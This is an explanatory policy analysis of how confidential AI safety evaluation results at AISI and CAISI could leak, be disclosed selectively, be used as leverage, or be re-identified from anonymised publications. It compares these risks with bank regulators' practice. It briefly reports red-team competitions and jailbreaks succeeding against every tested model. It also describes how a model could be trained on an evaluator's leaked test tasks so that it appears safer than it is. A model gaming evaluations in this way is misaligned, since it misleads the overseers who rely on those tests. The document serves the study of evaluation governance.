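Selective disclosure can also help paying customers. In October 2012 a research firm, Medley Global Advisors, told its clients about confidential Fed discussions a day before the Fed published its own account. The public didn't learn that a senior official was involved until four and a half years later, in April 2017, when Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, resigned after admitting that he had discussed confidential matters with the firm's analyst. The information concerned monetary policy, not the condition of a bank.

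Misleading the public with a selective leak is probably easier with AI results than with bank examinations. Suppose an official tells a reporter that one company's safeguards broke in two hours, but leaves out that its rivals' broke in three. The claim is true, but readers will think the company is unusually careless. The company can't correct them because it doesn't know its rivals' times. A bank in the same position could at least point to its published accounts and the legal minimum for capital.

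### Using results as leverage

Officials can also keep a damaging fact secret and use it to demand something unrelated. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, did this in 2018 by offering to be lenient with the insurance company Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such conduct would violate the right to free speech. The Court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, not whether the allegation was true.

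The American government can put pressure on AI developers in more ways than most regulators can on the companies they supervise. It buys developers' models, controls exports and can exclude developers from contracts, as it tried to do with Anthropic during a dispute over military use. An official could hint that a poor safeguard result would lead to export restrictions unless the developer accepted the Pentagon's terms. The developer might struggle to prove this, especially if the threat were spoken. It could refuse to submit its next model, but the government would still have the old results.

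No public evidence shows that officials have used AI test results in this way. The closest event is the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No public document establishes whether CAISI's results influenced that decision, though Transformer's account suggests they mattered little. The Information reports that the administration has refused to release the framework documents, but these might not settle the question, because officials finished the framework in August, after the order.

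If the results did contribute to the order, whether that was misuse would depend on why officials relied on them. Export controls are partly meant to keep dangerous technology from adversaries, so a test that revealed a serious danger would be a good reason to use them. Relying on the results to punish Anthropic for the military dispute would be misuse.

### Which routes are most likely for AI results

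The table compares an AI evaluator with a financial regulator. The likelihoods are judgements, because no evaluator has a long enough record to calculate them from.

| Route | Likelihood at an AI evaluator | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff take knowledge to a new employer | Higher for each employee | Most of the best jobs are at the companies whose models they test |
| Hackers steal the results | Unclear | There are fewer computers to protect, but foreign spies have a strong motive |
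| Staff mishandle files | Lower overall | Far fewer people handle them |
| Staff trade shares | Lower | Few test scores would move a large company's share price |
| Officials disclose results selectively | Higher | Outsiders have few ways to check a claim about an unreleased model |
| Officials use results as leverage | Higher in the US | The government has many other dealings with developers and no clear purpose limit |

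The Goldman case is the most worrying precedent for an evaluator. Bansal knew a great deal when he left the New York Fed, but he still needed Gross to keep him up to date. AI results become outdated faster than bank examinations, so a former employee of the evaluator who joined a developer would soon need a contact like Gross too. When somebody leaves, the evaluator could quickly check which colleagues they worked with most closely and remind those colleagues what they may not discuss.

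Unpublished test methods would also be valuable to a developer. Goldman wanted the Fed's draft guide partly because it showed what examiners would look for. A bank could use that guide to improve its paperwork or its actual risk management. A developer with an evaluator's secret hacking tasks could train its model to refuse or fail them, making the model look safer than it is. The evaluator would then have to replace the tasks.

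### No known leak from AISI or CAISI

There is no publicly known case of confidential test results leaking from AISI or CAISI. People in the US government have told reporters about disputes over CAISI's work, but those leaks concerned policy, not developers' scores.

This clean record is weak evidence of good security. AISI has existed for three years, and CAISI signed its first agreements with developers a little over two years ago, so they have about five years of experience between them. If each had a 20% chance every year of a leak that became public, the chance of seeing none in those five combined years would still be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the yearly chance were 5%, it would be about 77%.

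Some leaks may also have gone undetected. The OCC breach lasted 21 months, so a similar one that began at AISI in early 2025 might only have come to light in late 2026. US agencies, including CAISI as part of NIST, have to tell Congress about major security incidents. British data protection law requires organisations to report many breaches of personal data, but a stolen table of test scores might contain no personal data.

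The financial cases could still make an evaluator look riskier than it is. The New York Fed had about 675 people in supervision in 2014, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff. If every employee were equally likely to leak something, a body with 100 employees would have about one-seventh as many leaks. The OCC exchanges sensitive emails with hundreds of banks, while an evaluator deals with a handful of developers. Regulators that have operated for decades have also had more time for leaks and misuse to occur.

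But the risk to pooled results depends more on how many people can see the whole comparison than on the total number of employees. If twenty people had that access at a large regulator and twenty at a small evaluator, the two bodies could face a similar risk from their own staff. A small evaluator such as CAISI, which ABC News described as "tiny", may even need to give a larger share of its staff access, because it has fewer people to divide the work between. It may also have fewer security specialists.

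A leak from an AI evaluator would probably also expose more of the industry than a leak from a bank regulator. The papers Gross gave Bansal mainly concerned one bank out of thousands, while a single page from an AI evaluator could rank every leading American developer. So an evaluator might have fewer leaks than a bank regulator and still expose more of the information it was supposed to protect.

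Misuse of AI results would also be harder to detect. The SEC could search trading records for people who had repeatedly bought shares just before good news. No similar record would show why a developer had brought a launch forward. Investigators would have to start with the evaluator's log of everyone who had opened the comparison. The evaluator could also make small, harmless changes to the wording of each person's copy, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its recipient. Neither method would catch someone who passed on a ranking from memory.

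## Whether comparisons can be published without exposing a developer

Even without a leak, an evaluator can expose a developer by publishing a figure that lets readers deduce confidential information. Leaving out companies' names or publishing only an average usually works well when the results cover thousands of firms. With only five, someone who follows the industry can often work out which developer an anonymised result belongs to, which is called re-identification.

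### Working backwards from an average

Suppose five developers' models take a test marked out of 100, and the evaluator publishes only the average, 60. The five scores must add up to 300. A reader who already knows that four of the models scored 80, 70, 55 and 50, which total 255, can work out that the fifth scored 45.

Few people would know four of the scores, but the evaluator might reveal the same information by publishing two averages. If it reports in March that four developers averaged 63.75, and in April that the average fell to 60 when a fifth joined, the total has risen from 255 to 300. The fifth developer therefore scored 45, and any reader who knows which developer joined can match it to that score.

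Rounding the average helps a little. If the evaluator rounds it to the nearest whole number, a reader who knows four of the scores can still place the fifth between 42.5 and 47.5. Rounding to the nearest ten widens that range to between 20 and 70, but then the public can't tell an average of 56 from one of 64, a difference that could be a year's progress.

### Matching labels to names

The evaluator could instead publish all five scores under labels such as "Model A". There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match five labels to five names, but if a chart shows that two of the models came out in spring and three in autumn, only 2 × 6 = 12 remain. If public tests already rank the models within each group, and the evaluator's test ranks them in the same order, only one way remains.

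A match like this can be wrong, because models don't rank in the same order on every test. A wrong match could hurt a company that had done well, and the evaluator couldn't correct it without revealing more.

In May 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first test results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which labelled five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that nobody outside AISI knew their names. However, the public could already use all five models, and AISI had tested them on 95 public hacking puzzles written for students. Anyone could have tried to identify them by giving the same puzzles to the leading models and looking for similar scores.

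AISI also gave each model the same colour label in every test. A reader who identified Green from its hacking score would have learned that Green answered up to 28% of one set of harmful questions without any jailbreak. New labels for each test would have prevented this, but would have hidden whether the model with the best hacking score had weak safeguards.

The developers could work out which model was which more easily than other readers, because AISI sent each of them the detailed findings for its own model. A developer that recognised its own colour would have had only 24 ways to match the other four colours to models.

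### Adding random noise

Differential privacy is a stricter method. The publisher adds random noise to a figure so that one firm's score barely affects what readers see. If one firm's score changes by any amount, the probability of any published result can change by at most a factor of *e* to the power ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. The publisher chooses ε, the privacy parameter, and a smaller value gives more privacy.

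The amount of noise depends on how far one firm could move the figure. In an average of *n* scores between 0 and 100, one firm can move the result by at most 100/*n* points. Publishers often use Laplace noise, which is usually close to zero but occasionally large. Its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is:

√2 × 100 ÷ (*n* × ε)

With five developers and ε set to 1, one developer can move the average by 20 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 28 points. The published average has a 37% chance of being wrong by more than 20 points. With 4,000 banks, one bank can move the average by only 0.025 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.035 points, which is too small to notice.

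The noise would protect the fifth developer in the earlier example. A reader who knew the other four scores and tried to work out the fifth from the average would multiply the error by five, giving a standard deviation of about 141 points on a test marked out of 100. But the noise would also make the average useless to everyone else. The evaluator would need about 141 developers to reduce the noise to a standard deviation of one point.

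Accepting less privacy doesn't solve the problem. Setting ε to 10 would cut the standard deviation to about 2.8 points, but some published results could then be 22,000 times as likely with one score as with another, which is very weak protection. Publishing repeatedly weakens it further, because readers can average several noisy figures to remove much of the noise. Differential privacy is therefore a poor method for an industry with five or six leading developers, though it works well for a census or a large banking system.

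An evaluator can better protect developers by publishing a statistic that depends less on any one of them. For example, the AI Security Institute's published doubling time for hacking tasks barely changes when any one model is left out, and nobody could work out one model's score from that single figure. This protection is weaker than a mathematical guarantee, because leaving out all of one developer's models might change the figure more. Frequent updates could also reveal information about a model, since a sudden change just after its release would suggest how well it did.

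### What AISI hid in the Trends Report

The AI Security Institute said the anonymised results in its Trends Report were meant to show broad trends, "not to benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Some of the charts hide the identities of models and companies much better than others.

| Charts | What AISI shows | Clues | Could a reader identify a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities over time | Mostly the best result so far | Release date; sometimes the type of model | Often |
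| Practice network | One unnamed row per model | Approximate release date | Sometimes |
| Time needed to break safeguards | Models A and B; Providers 1 and 2 | Six months between the releases of A and B | Probably not |
| Safeguards and intelligence | Providers A to F | Public GPQA scores; a paper with names | Very likely |
| Stages of self-replication | Models A to E | They were the five best in the third quarter of 2025 | Perhaps |
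| Persuasion | Unnamed points and lettered models | Computing used in training; a paper with names | Yes |
| Open and closed models | Data from Artificial Analysis and METR | Both organisations publish names | Yes |

The charts of abilities over time mainly show the leading result at each date. A reader who matches a result to a release date will usually learn which company was ahead, and that company would probably be happy to advertise it. The charts mostly hide weaker models, but not completely. If readers know that AISI tested a model released in June, and the leading result did not rise in June, they can tell that the model didn't beat it.

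Later publications can also undo the anonymity. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* charted hacking scores for named models going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo. AISI grouped the tasks by the same difficulty levels as in the Trends Report and, for the older models, again averaged ten attempts. Someone who compared the two publications' charts could probably identify many of the models that AISI had left unnamed four months earlier.

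The persuasion results were never really anonymous, because AISI pointed readers to a study that had already named the models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far conversations with each model shifted British adults' political opinions. One of AISI's charts plots this shift against the estimated computing used to train each model. The study's compute estimate for xAI's Grok 3 is more than twice that for any other model, so Grok 3 must be the point furthest to the right. Grok 3 shifted opinions by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with nearly 12 for the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

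Another chart compares "open-source model A" with "open-source model B", but the experiment included only two open-source models, the small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. A third chart shows the accuracy of three closed models, and AISI describes Models A and C as the most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o the same way, so Models A and C are very likely those two.

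The chart of safeguards and intelligence is nearly as easy to decode. It uses attacks from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, a testing company, in spring 2025. Their paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), names the models in the competition, which came from eight companies, and makes the same comparison with GPQA scores. There are 20,160 ways to match six letters to eight companies, but a reader could use the paper and the public GPQA scores to rule out almost all of them.

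AISI hid the developers' identities much better when it published the safeguard times. Breaking Provider 1's safeguards took 30 minutes, and breaking Provider 2's took about ten times as long. AISI gives no release dates for either provider and doesn't refer readers to a paper that names them. The two developers might recognise their own results from AISI's feedback, but that wouldn't tell either of them who the other was.

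AISI seems to have left out names mainly to stop people from reading the report as a ranking, since it had helped publish some of the same names elsewhere. It gave the most protection to the times needed to break safeguards, which are also among the results that would help an attacker most.

### What the Federal Reserve publishes about banks

The Federal Reserve's twice-yearly Supervision and Regulation Report describes problems across the banking system without revealing any bank's confidential rating. *Supervisory Developments*, a chapter of the 2026 report, covers about 3,600 organisations that the Fed supervised at the end of 2025. Most were small, and 3,316 had less than $10 billion in assets.

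For that group, the Fed reports 1,007 unresolved demands to fix problems, most commonly in computer systems and day-to-day operations. A small bank can learn from this where others are struggling, and the public can learn what supervisors are worried about, but nobody could use it to work out which of the 3,316 had a problem.

The Fed has to be more careful with the eight largest American banks. It reports that they had 121 unresolved demands between them, an average of about 15. A bank with 30 could work out that the other seven averaged 13, but not how many each had. The total also mixes serious problems with smaller ones, so it would be a poor way to rank banks. When the Fed publishes the share of large banks it considers well managed, it combines the eight with other large firms.

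An AI evaluator could partly follow this approach by reporting, for example, that it had found a hypothetical 40 unrepaired weaknesses across five developers and that most involved one kind of attack. Legislators and researchers would learn where the industry needed to improve without seeing a score for any company. But five developers would be a smaller group than any group of banks for which the Fed gives such a count. If only one of the five sold a product that operated a computer for its user, even a general remark about weaknesses in such products would identify that developer.

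Although the Fed relies on anonymity in some cases, it names each bank in its annual stress test results, so investors can compare the large banks directly. An evaluator that relies on voluntary access would find it harder to publish named results.

### Waiting until release

The simplest alternative to hiding names is to delay publication. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarizes tests that the American and British institutes ran before Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024. AISI posted about the results on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

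Waiting to publish protects the launch date and stops competitors from learning about a model before they can test it themselves, but it doesn't hide a developer's rank. In its post on Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute reported that the model completed an average of 22 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Both models are Anthropic's, but the post's chart of the results also includes several of OpenAI's, so readers can compare the two companies.

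Publishing results after a model's release still helps customers and researchers, but the delay doesn't protect details of safeguards that the company reuses in its next model. The evaluator also needs a clear definition of "release", since a rule against publishing before general public access might have kept AISI's results on Mythos Preview secret indefinitely.

### Ranges and industry-wide statements

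Ranges can hide small differences between companies. If an evaluator sorted the five invented scores into bands of 20 points, 55, 50 and 45 would all fall between 40 and 59, so readers couldn't rank those three companies. But 70 would be alone in the next band and 80 alone at the top, so if the companies were named, readers would still know which came first and second.

Two bands divided at 60 would hide more. Readers would see two companies above the line and three below it, but not the order within each group. That would be enough for a buyer who only wanted to know whether a model met a minimum standard. However, a model that scored 59 would look much worse than one that scored 60.

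Ranges work even better when they describe a group of models. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* names the models it tested in 2026 but gives its internal 2025 results only as a gap of six to ten months. A government can use that range to estimate how long defenders have to prepare, but a competitor learns almost nothing from it about any particular model.

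An evaluator can also avoid ranking developers by reporting a finding about the whole industry. AISI did this in 2024, when it reported that basic jailbreaks worked on all the models it had tested, and again in 2025 with its finding on universal jailbreaks. Such a statement reveals the same weakness in every company, so it gives none of them an advantage. Officials can use it to plan for safeguards to fail sometimes, but it doesn't help customers choose a safer product.

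Saying that most models failed a test is less neutral than saying that every model failed. If an evaluator announced that four of five models had failed, the public wouldn't know which one had passed, but the developer that passed would know that all four of its rivals had failed. Each of the other developers would know that three of its four rivals had failed.

### Telling each developer its own position

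An evaluator could privately tell each developer only its own rank, such as third out of five, instead of publishing a comparison. Each developer would learn whether it had fallen behind without seeing anyone else's score. This information is most useful for safeguards.

Even a rank can reveal something about a rival. A company ranked second could guess that an obvious market leader had come first. The company ranked first would learn that no rival was ahead of it and might put less effort into its safeguards. If all five companies shared their notes, they could reconstruct the whole ranking, so the evaluator would need a rule against sharing them. Telling a developer only that testers broke its safeguards sooner than most, without giving its rank, would usually be enough to prompt repairs.

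The Federal Reserve moved some banks closer to the same difficulty in 2026, when it began reviewing large banks outside the top eight in smaller groups, chosen by size, complexity, business and risk. Smaller groups make the confidential comparisons that participants receive more relevant, but they also make it easier for each bank to guess who the others are.

Private notes to developers don't inform the public, so they can't replace publication. An evaluator that sends them also has to consider what else it has published, because a developer that knows its own rank can use it to work out which developer is which in an anonymous chart.

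### Publishing with the developers' consent

An evaluator could ask each developer for permission to publish its score, but a developer's refusal may itself reveal it.

Suppose the five companies know their own scores, and those with 80 and 70 agree to publication. The other three scores, 55, 50 and 45, average 50. If readers assume that each silent company scored about 50, the company with 55 looks worse than it is, so it agrees too. The remaining two scores average 47.5, which gives the company with 50 a reason to agree. Only the company with 45 is left, and everyone can see that it came last. If the evaluator has also published the average of all five scores, readers can calculate that company's exact score.

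This would probably happen less neatly in practice, because companies also refuse for reasons unrelated to their scores, such as a general policy of secrecy. But they would still face pressure to agree.

Asking for consent before the test would be fairer, since nobody would yet know the results. A developer that expected to do badly could still refuse, but the evaluator couldn't publish only the scores that companies liked. Advance consent would be especially useful for comparing safeguards, because the evaluator and the developers could agree to publish how long the protections lasted and to keep the successful attacks secret.

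The 2025 competition shows that developers will sometimes support a test whose results they can't control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among its sponsors. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, without knowing which model they were attacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* then reported success rates for named models, with Anthropic's Claude models the hardest to break. The paper doesn't describe what the sponsors had agreed about publication. Attackers eventually succeeded against every model, which may have made the ranking less embarrassing for developers near the bottom.
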